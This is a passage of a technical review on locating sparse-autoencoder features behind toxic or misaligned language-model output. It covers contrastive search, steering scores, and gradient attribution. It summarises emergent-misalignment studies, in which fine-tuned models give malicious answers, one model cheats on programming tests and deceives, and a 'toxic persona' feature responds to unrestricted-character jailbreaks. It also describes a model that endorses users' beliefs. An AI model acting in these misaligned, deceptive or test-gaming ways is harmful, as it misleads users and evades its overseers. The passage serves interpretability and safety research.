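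Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used a detailed version of this design to find biology features. They took two Gemma Scope SAEs of about 65,000 features each and compared activations on a biology textbook with those on history and geology textbooks. They discarded features that were barely active on the biology text, ranked the rest by how specific their activations were to biology and how concentrated they were in particular parts of the book, and kept the top 30,000.

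For each remaining feature, a language model received an existing description, sentences from the biology book that activate the feature, and sentences from the other books. It judged whether the described concept was visible in the biology sentences, whether the concept belonged to biology or was incidental, and whether it fit biology better than the other books. The model also had to identify the sentences that supported its first judgement and justify the others in a sentence.

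This method checks each label against evidence, which is safer than searching the labels alone. In a search for toxicity, the first question could expose a wrong label, and the third could remove features for general rudeness or slang if the comparison texts contained enough of both. Before passing features to the language model, Winnicki and colleagues discard those whose descriptions concern only surface forms. That rule would need to change, because it could easily discard a feature for one slur.

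They tested the design only on biology. Their evidence is that a map of the selected features reproduces the textbook's division into chapters and sections. This suggests that the selection was sensible overall, but it doesn't measure how often the judge was right about individual features. The filter passed almost a quarter of all features, so the selection depended mostly on the judge.

*Qwen-Scope* starts with the labels. To choose features for generating safety training data, the Qwen Team had a judge model score each label's relevance between 0 and 1. The team kept the features above a threshold and gave priority to those that no text in their existing safety data activated. A contrastive filter based on the same data would have discarded these features. The team later checked that each generated request activates its feature. This check can expose labels that wrongly suggest a link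 to safety, but it can't find safety-related features whose labels omit that link.

Labels may be unnecessary for detection alone, as *Qwen-Scope*'s toxicity classifier shows. They are more useful for explaining the classifier's false alarms, separating threats from profanity, and finding features that the available toxic texts don't activate.

### Refusals and mild wording

Many language models avoid repeating offensive language, which could distort the labels of toxicity features. An explainer might refuse to describe passages full of slurs, or write "strong language" where "slurs against immigrants" would be accurate. A judge looking for hate speech could then miss the feature. The same reluctance could also distort tests of the labels. If a model asked to write texts that fit the label "racial slurs" produces only mild insults, the feature may not activate, and a correct label will seem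 wrong.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Some explainers describe offensive features plainly. An example label in Weng and colleagues' study describes words used to insult people and spells out a swear word, and Neuronpedia's labels for the GPT-2 profanity feature explicitly mention profanity. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same study, but Weng and colleagues give no refusal rates, so there is no reason to attribute the gap to caution. They do report that QwQ-32B produced repetitive and garbled answers, but this was on samples of code.

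Refusals could be hard to notice in a large pipeline. Winnicki and colleagues drop undescribed features before the judging stage. That is reasonable for biology, but in a search for toxicity, if a refusal were recorded as a missing label, the pipeline would drop the feature without anyone reading it.

Researchers could measure the effect by comparing features that fire mostly on offensive passages with features of similar frequency that fire on harmless ones. A higher rate of missing labels in the first group would suggest refusals. To detect mild wording, they could have people label a sample of the first group and check whether a judge model accepts the human labels more often than the automated ones.

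## Does a feature that detects toxicity also produce it?

A feature that detects toxicity often doesn't produce it. Contrastive scores and labels describe the text on which a feature fires, but steering depends on what the feature adds to the model's activations. A feature that responds reliably to a word can have almost no useful effect on what the model writes, and some features that promote unpleasant words fire on harmless text.

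Researchers can test whether a feature affects the model's output by amplifying it and measuring how the next-token predictions change. This takes seconds per feature, fast enough to test a shortlist from a contrastive search. The test works best for features that promote particular words, and most of the evidence for it comes from concepts other than toxicity.

### Why existing text cannot settle the question

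Scores computed on existing text depend only on a feature's activations, not on its decoder vector. Replacing the decoder vector with a random one would leave the feature's firing frequency, Cohen's d and AUC unchanged, but it would change the effect of steering with the feature. These scores therefore can't show what steering would do, even with more text or stricter statistics.

Training links a feature's encoder and decoder, because the decoder vector has to help reconstruct the activations that made the feature fire. But later layers may use the decoder vector's direction to predict something other than the words that activated the feature.

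In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the text that activates a feature differs in meaning from the tokens the feature promotes under steering. They built an agent that writes a separate description of each. For 215 Gemma-2-2B features, both descriptions passed the agent's tests. The two meanings were the same for only 29.3% of these features. They were different but related for another 63.7%, such as a feature that activates on tourism and promotes place names like "Malibu". For the remaining 7%, the evidence did not establish a connection.

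One example feature fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". A contrastive search would probably miss it, because "alone" is common in clean text. The percentages depend on how strictly "the same meaning" is defined. A language model judged whether meanings matched, and the researchers reviewed its judgments.

Labels based on activating text have the same limitation, because they describe when a feature fires and don't necessarily show what it does under steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered with features whose top-activating passages were disclaimers by an AI about itself. Qwen3-1.7B switched to a contemplative voice, and Gemma-2-2B began to write as "we".

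An SAE's interpretability score only weakly predicts how well its features steer. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and measured interpretability by how well language models could predict the features' activations. The rank correlation with steering performance was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

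### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed one score for a feature's input side and one for its output side. Both scores start from a list of tokens that the feature should promote. The model uses its unembedding matrix $W_U$ to turn its final activation into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies the same matrix to the feature's normalised decoder vector $d_i$, and the 20 tokens with the highest resulting values form the list $L_i$.

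The input score measures whether the feature fires on the same tokens that it should promote. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If $T_i$ is the set of these tokens, the score is

$$S_{in}(i) = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature really does promote the listed tokens. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the researchers increase the feature's activation by 10 times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. With $r$ as its rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, they compute

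$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{out}(i) = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

After a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{original}}$ is usually close to zero for the listed tokens, so one steered pass through the model is enough. The rank has little effect on the score in practice. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even the token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability.

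Two features show the difference between detecting a concept and producing it. One at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. Another feature, at layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

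Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between scored low on both.

Few features scored high on both measures. Those that did often responded to one word and promoted another that goes with it. Steering with a feature for "contact", for example, produced "lenses". A slur feature that promotes words like "apology" would fit the same pattern.

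### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

Arad and colleagues first counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in steered text. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 listed tokens per text to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this measure counts the same tokens the output score uses, so some improvement was almost certain.

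AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It pairs features with written descriptions of concepts from ordinary text, mathematics and code. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, relates to the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so failing on any one gives a low score.

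| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

*AxBench steering scores for Gemma-2-9B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.*

The strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered results with the lower SAE scores published in AxBench. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best filtered SAE result.

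These averages also cover only the features that passed the filter. The filter removes features that steer poorly but doesn't replace them with better ones for the same concept, so if every toxicity candidate in an SAE failed, the researcher would have none left.

Attempts to reproduce the gain have had mixed results. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that selecting features by output score improved steering in all three of their models, including Gemma-2-2B, where the AxBench score rose from 0.133 to 0.233. Liu, Li and colleagues found no benefit in the same model. Their figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than no filter, averaged over different levels of strictness. The two studies used different layers and SAEs, either of which might explain the conflict. The filter is promising, but it is worth testing on a given SAE before relying on it.

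Wang, Hu and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no token list. They take the $k$ most probable next tokens and average their negative log-probabilities, once before and once after amplifying the feature:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{original}} \qquad\qquad C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Selecting features with large changes in either direction gave scores of 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B (compared with 0.233 for the output score), 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B (compared with 0.292) and 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B (compared with 0.255). These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each SAE.

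This measure can show that a feature affects the model's confidence, but not whether it makes the text more toxic. If a feature replaces five polite words with five insults of the same probabilities, $\Delta C_k$ is zero, while a feature that raises the probability of a comma can score highly.

### What the weights reveal without any text

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analyse both sides of a feature using only the weights of the model and the SAE. If $w_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, they compute

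$$e_i = W_E\,w_i \qquad\qquad u_i = W_U\,\text{Norm}(d_i)$$

The feature should activate on the tokens with the highest values in $e_i$ and promote the tokens with the highest values in $u_i$. Neither calculation needs a dataset or a language model to write labels. Computing $u_i$ for all 425,984 features in the narrow Gemma-2-2B SAEs takes about 500 trillion operations, or a few seconds on a modern data-centre GPU.

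Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling, have similar embeddings and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. On average, about a quarter of features per layer met these criteria for $u_i$ in the two Gemma models. The spelling rule would need to change in a search for toxicity, because it favours variants of one swear word over a list such as "idiot", "scum" and "pathetic", which could belong to a more useful feature.

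They tested the predictions by ablation. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they set semantic features to zero on the text that activated them most and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the non-semantic feature. This is good evidence that the token list predicts a real effect, at least on text where the feature is active.

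The results depend on the layer and the model. In Llama, almost no early features promote a clear set of tokens, but more than half do at the final layer. Features that activate on a clear set of tokens become less common in later layers. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so in its early layers the list of tokens a feature promotes can repeat the words that activate it. An early Gemma feature with slurs on its list may therefore detect slurs without producing them.

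Some features have no clear token list because they act on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng identified features that should strongly affect where the next layer attends. Ablating one typically changed attention at least nine times as much as ablating a matched feature, and often far more. A feature like this could help a model pick up an insult from earlier in a conversation without making any offensive word more likely.

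### Hostility without fixed words

The output score depends on a short list of tokens, so it suits a feature that promotes one swear word better than one that promotes many insults. Suppose a feature gives each of 20 insults a 3% chance of being the next word. The model would write an insult 60% of the time, but the feature's output score would be only about 0.03, because the score uses the probability of a single token. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would discard the feature.

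Sarcasm and contempt are even harder to detect because they often use ordinary words. A feature that makes a model's output condescending might slightly raise the probability of "obviously", "you" and "people", which don't look toxic in a list. The neutral prompt may also hide such a feature, since "In my experience," includes no target for rudeness and no earlier remark to answer.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) gives a related warning, although it studies toxic directions in a model's activations rather than SAE features. In the version of GPT-2 it examines, directions from the middle layers project onto swear words, while those from the last two layers project onto single letters and words such as "and" and "the". *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) also notes that existing methods for selecting and validating features, including the output score,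 do not generally separate abstract features from those tied to particular tokens.

Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that filtering by output score could also remove useful features. Their best feature at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B reduced toxicity as much as their best one at layer 20. Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero in the part of the model that includes layer 10, so a strict filter might well have removed the layer 10 feature. A low output score is therefore a reason to test a toxicity feature last, but not to rule it out.

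### Can researchers predict how strongly to steer?

Features also differ in how much steering they need. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) tries to predict the amount from the SAE's weights, using features related to refusal.

They began with a contrastive shortlist of the 300 features whose firing frequency differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text. They then amplified each feature and summed the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. They dropped features with a total below 0.01, which means that steering had moved less than half a percentage point of probability between tokens. This test needs no token list, but the threshold is lenient. It left 75 or 100 features in the Gemma experiments and removed none of the 300 in Llama-3.1-8B.

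For each remaining feature, Khan and colleagues found the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with two measures of how crowded the feature's surroundings are. One is the highest cosine similarity between the feature's decoder vector and any other feature's. The other, neighbour density, is the average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

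Features with more close neighbours tended to need weaker steering. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the required strength was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55. It ranged from −0.29 to −0.51 at layers 20 and 22 of Gemma-2-2B and was about −0.2 in Llama. The geometric measures could separate features that were easy to steer from those that were hard to steer, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.82. They could not predict the strength needed, so researchers would still have to try several strengths.

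A likely explanation is that steering with one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Toxicity features might behave similarly if an SAE represents insults with many neighbouring features.

The relationship disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, near the output. In Qwen3-8B, crowded features were somewhat more likely not to reach the target, and among those that did, density had almost no relationship with the required strength. Khan and colleagues tested only amplification, whereas detoxification usually subtracts a feature.

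### Can they predict side effects?

A feature that is easy to steer isn't necessarily safe to steer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four models, using Wikipedia text. Duan added each feature's decoder vector and measured two things. Stability is how consistently the feature changes the logits from one text to another. If $\Delta_x$ is the change on text $x$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change, it is

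$$\text{stability} = \text{mean}_x\,\big|\cos(\Delta_x, \bar\Delta)\big|$$

Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

Duan then trained a linear model to predict both from properties measurable without steering, such as how crowded the decoder vectors are, which features fire together, and how strongly a feature affects the logits. Its predictions were better than those based on firing frequency or activation strength alone in all four language models, though the advantage was smallest in Gemma-2-2B.

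To test whether predicting side effects helps with selecting features, Duan ranked new features by their predicted side effects and compared 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking on new text.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean vs messy | Collateral spread: predicted clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
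| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures. The most useful predictor also varied between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. Training a new predictor requires steering with a few hundred features first, so for a shortlist of 20 toxicity features, measuring the side effects directly would be simpler.

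Khan and colleagues found crowded features easier to steer, but Duan found that in GPT-2 they disturbed more features in later layers, with a correlation of 0.47. Choosing toxicity features for ease of steering could therefore increase the damage to unrelated abilities, though neither study tested this on toxicity.

### A two-step search for toxicity

These results suggest a contrastive shortlist followed by a causal test:

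1. Run toxic and clean texts through the model, score every feature and keep a few hundred candidates. The cost per feature is close to zero.
2. Amplify each candidate on several neutral prompts to see whether it affects the output. Then subtract the most promising ones while the model continues toxic prompts, and measure toxicity, fluency and relevance.

Arad and colleagues report that computing an output score takes six seconds per feature on one Nvidia A40 GPU. At that speed, scoring 300 candidates takes half an hour. Scoring all 16,384 features in one narrow Gemma-2-2B SAE would take 27 hours, and all 26 layers would take about 30 days. Six seconds is long for one pass over a few words, so processing features in batches would probably be much faster.

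Testing the effect on toxicity takes more work. At the scale Goyal and colleagues used, testing 20 features would require about 120,000 continuations. A first round on the same features, with 100 prompts and two steering strengths, would require 4,000.

The relevance check matters because steering can reduce toxicity by making the model change the subject. In an example from *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers with SAE features across several layers, a judge's toxicity rating fell from 2 to 0 and its fluency rating rose. But the prompt was an angry complaint about a website link, and the steered text drifted to homes given to families.

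Researchers have tested the parts of this procedure on different concepts:

| Step | Tested on toxicity | Tested on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive shortlist | *Qwen-Scope* for detection; Eshraghi and colleagues for steering | Khan and colleagues on refusal |
| Effect on next-token predictions | | Arad and colleagues on AxBench; Khan and colleagues on refusal |
| Steering on toxic prompts | Goyal and colleagues, after checking labels by hand | |
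| Predicting strength or side effects | | Khan and colleagues on refusal; Duan on general features |

The contrastive shortlist has the best supporting evidence on toxicity, but a feature's rank only roughly predicts how well it steers. In detoxification tests by Liu, Wang and Zou, some partly random selections from the top-ranked features worked better than the highest-scoring ones. It therefore makes sense to test candidates from across the whole shortlist.

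Causal tests can't recover features that the shortlist has already excluded. These include the feature for "alone" and features that contribute to a toxic continuation before any offensive word appears. To find the second kind, researchers could label each prompt by whether the model's continuation is toxic, not by whether the prompt is, and compare activations only on the prompts. They could also use attribution to trace a toxic answer back to the features that contributed to it.

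## Can toxic answers be traced back to features?

Researchers have used two methods to trace harmful answers back to individual features, though the answers were malicious rather than specifically toxic. Model diffing compares feature activations in a model before and after training that made it behave badly. Attribution uses gradients in a single model to estimate which features led it to write a bad answer instead of a good one.

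Neither method needs a collection of toxic text, so both could find features that a toxic-text search misses, such as those active before anything offensive appears. But both work only if the model already shows the behaviour and a grader can recognise it.

### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it give malicious answers in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

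Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Their search had four steps:

1. Run 44 open-ended questions through the original and the fine-tuned model. For each feature, average the activations over all tokens except the system message, and subtract: $\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$.
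2. Rank the features by $\Delta_i$ and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effects.

A language model graded the answers. It counted an answer as misaligned if the answer showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

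At one answer per question, step 3 takes 44,000 answers and step 4 takes 26,400. Steering with all 2.1 million features would take more than 92 million.

The ranking in step 2 is only a rough guide to what a feature causes. Wang and colleagues number each feature by its rank, and the final ten range from #10 to #573. A shortlist of 100 would have included only four of them. The fixed strength in step 3 may also have excluded useful features, since Khan and colleagues found that features differ in how much steering they need.

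The search also relies on questions already known to bring out the bad behaviour. To test whether step 2 could work without them, Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Eight of the ten features were still in the top 1,000, and the four most relevant ranked between 45th and 73rd. Steps 3 and 4 would still need questions and a grader.

### The toxic persona feature

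Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime pilots joking about firing on houses. In chat logs, it activates on passages that users flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

The feature that Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona" responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. They therefore interpret the feature as representing a type of character.

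Steering gives direct evidence that the feature causes misaligned answers. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Strengthening it also made the answers in every bad-advice training set more probable and those in almost all the good-advice sets less probable. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours activating this feature, which could explain why training on bad advice in one area leads to misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

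The rise in the feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the main comparison. This result is partly circular, because the ranking that identified the feature used nine of the same misaligned models. Models that scored zero for misalignment on the usual 44 questions provide more independent evidence. The feature was already noticeably more active in such models when only 5% of the training examples were bad. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that was trained to cheat on programming tests and was more deceptive in other tests.

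The feature doesn't detect every kind of misalignment, however. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that were both misaligned and somewhat incoherent, and the feature was not very active in these models.

Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for scathing reviews. These are closer to mockery and contempt than to profanity.

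### Why offensive words might not reveal it

The toxic persona feature seems to respond to a kind of speaker, whereas a list of offensive words has no speaker or story. Wang and colleagues note that the feature's strongest activations often don't fall on the words that most clearly indicate misalignment. In the pilots' conversation, for example, most of the words are ordinary, and the cruelty comes from what the men find funny.

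On a list of slurs, features for particular words might therefore rank above the broader feature. The SAE allows only 64 active features per token, so these narrower features could also push its activation to zero.

The tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes might not help either. They include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but also "allot" and "/car", so a person looking for insults could easily discard the feature.

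A contrastive search would be more likely to find the feature if its toxic set included long passages of dialogue. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with a word list or a contrastive search, so it is uncertain which of these would have found it.

Diffing can also reveal features that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in web text it responds to instructional content. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models.

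Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect when researchers subtracted them from the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, but weakening one isn't enough to cause it. A search for features more active on toxic text would probably miss them, even though strengthening one might reduce toxicity.

### Replications in open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public weights. They compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This comparison filters out features that change only because of the subject.

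They took the 200 features with the largest increases in each field and the 200 with the largest decreases. They then read the features' automated labels and chose about 30 per model by hand.

| Model | Features chosen | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
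| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

*Results of strengthening single features, with at most 10% of answers incoherent.*

About 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, had a larger effect than the harmful fine-tuning, which produced misaligned answers at most 35% of the time. This feature activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

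A feature's rank by change in activation did not predict how well it steered the model. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists. The average misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by hand. Finding effective features therefore depended largely on reading their labels.

This brings back the manual labour that automated methods are meant to replace. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the process is expensive and subjective and can miss features with misleading labels. Their test uses 240 answers per feature, so steering with each of the 200 features on a list would take 48,000 answers at each strength. For models of this size, testing every feature this way may be a reasonable alternative to reading labels.

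The features that caused misalignment were not always the best for removing it. The strongest feature in Gemma 2 and the strongest in Qwen both failed to restore good behaviour across all three fields. Researchers who want to reduce toxicity should therefore test suppression directly, because a feature that makes a model more toxic when strengthened may do little when subtracted.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose features in Llama-3.1-8B that caused misalignment when steered in the original model and reduced it when steered the opposite way in the misaligned model. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for shifting these features in the harmful direction.

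Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that, at one penalty strength, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six fields, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. They measured both on prompts they had not used to choose the features. The result suggests that harmful training normally works through these features, which steering alone can't show. Misalignment returned when training continued longer, apparently through other features or layers.

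### Tracing an answer with gradients

Diffing needs two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a method that needs only one model and is less likely to select features that don't cause the behaviour. It estimates how much less probable an answer would have been if a feature had been at its average level.

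Let $h_t$ be the model's activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar h$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the decoder vector of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. The projection $h_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation extends in the feature's direction. Let $L$ be the loss on the answer, the negative logarithm of its probability.

Replacing $h_t \cdot d_i$ with its average, $\bar h \cdot d_i$, changes the loss by $\Delta L_{i,t}$. If $\Delta L_{i,t}$ is positive, the answer has become less probable, so the feature had been contributing to it.

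Measuring this exactly would require a separate run of the model for each feature. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $h_t$. A small step of size $s$ in the direction $d_i$ changes the loss by about $s\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$. Moving the projection to its average is a step of size $(\bar h - h_t) \cdot d_i$, so

$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx (g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((\bar h - h_t) \cdot d_i\big) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_i\big)$$

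This estimate is the feature's attribution at token $t$. One forward and one backward pass through the model give $g_t$ for every token, and each feature then needs two dot products. For 70 answers and two million features, the method takes 70 backward passes instead of 140 million runs.

An attribution is large and positive when a feature makes the answer more probable and activates more strongly than usual on the prompt. Ranking features by the gradient alone would also give high scores to features that could have produced the answer but did not contribute to it.

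The formula uses only the direction of the feature's decoder vector, not the SAE's encoder. An inactive feature can therefore receive a high attribution if active features point in a similar direction.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks a model how to get a neighbour to turn down their music. The model sometimes replies politely and sometimes contemptuously. The table gives the values of three features at one token of the prompt.

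| | Contempt | Noise complaints | Slurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection minus its average | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Gradient for the contemptuous answer | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Gradient for the polite answer | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Attribution for the contemptuous answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Attribution for the polite answer | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Difference in attribution | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The contempt feature's attribution for the contemptuous answer is −(−0.08) × 5 = 0.40. Setting the feature to its average would multiply that answer's probability by about $e^{-0.40}$, or 0.67. The attribution for the polite answer is −0.02 × 5 = −0.10, so the same change would raise its probability by about 11%. The attributions differ by 0.50, so the feature multiplied the ratio of the contemptuous answer's probability to the polite answer's by about $e^{0.50}$, or 1.65.

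The noise complaints feature has the highest attribution for the contemptuous answer, but it contributes just as much to the polite answer. Subtracting its attribution for one answer from its attribution for the other therefore cancels it out. The slurs feature has a steep gradient but is no more active than usual on this prompt, so its attribution is zero.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the model's activations on the prompt are identical, and comparing them would give a difference of zero for every feature. Attribution can separate the features because the gradients differ between the two answers. To reduce noise, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the difference in attribution over the prompt's tokens and then over many pairs of answers.

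### Two case studies

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair from the same prompt, and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these features promote words such as "outrage", "murdering", "hypocrisy" and "pathetic".

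In the second, the model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. This study used 148 pairs.

To test the features, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted each one from the misaligned model and added it to a separate model that did not show the behaviour. They did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the activation-difference list did, and their average effect was larger.

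This is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist than diffing, at least for these two behaviours. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect diffing to do even worse after broader training, because more features would change for unrelated reasons, but they did not test this.

### The provocative feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

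GPT-5 described the texts that activate the feature most strongly as long political arguments about policy, governance and ideological conflict. But it described the answers that steering produced as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. The tokens the feature promotes, such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", fit these answers better than they fit the activating texts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore named it the "provocative" feature.

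A keyword search for toxicity would miss this feature if its label mentioned only political argument. A contrastive search could also give it a low score if the clean set included heated but civil political debate. Attribution found it because the method needs neither a label nor a clean set. Subtracting the feature might make a model more civil, but it might also make the model worse at arguing about politics, which the case studies did not test.

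### How accurate is the estimate?

The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature moves from its actual value to its average. This assumption can fail when a model is almost certain to write an insult. A small change in the feature may then have hardly any effect, so the gradient is near zero, even if removing the feature completely would prevent the insult. A method called integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values, but it takes more computation.

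Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradient estimates on four combinations of model and SAE. Their tasks included completing a sentence about which language people speak in Turkey. In 91–97% of cases where ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less probable. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of cases. It used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt.

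Guo and colleagues also used both kinds of score to choose sets of features. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than ablating those chosen by correlations, rank tests or probe coefficients. These results support using attribution to shortlist features. They are weaker evidence that attribution can predict the effect of strong steering on a long answer, since its estimates are reliable only for fairly small changes.

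### Has anyone traced toxic output this way?

Neither method seems to have been run specifically on toxic output. Under the grading instructions in Wang and colleagues' study, misaligned answers included explicitly racist or sexist statements, advice to commit crimes, and fantasies of controlling people. This category only partly overlaps with toxicity, since advice to rob a bank can be polite and a rude reply may be harmless. The toxic persona and provocative features are good candidates for reducing toxicity, but their effect on a toxicity detector's score is unknown.

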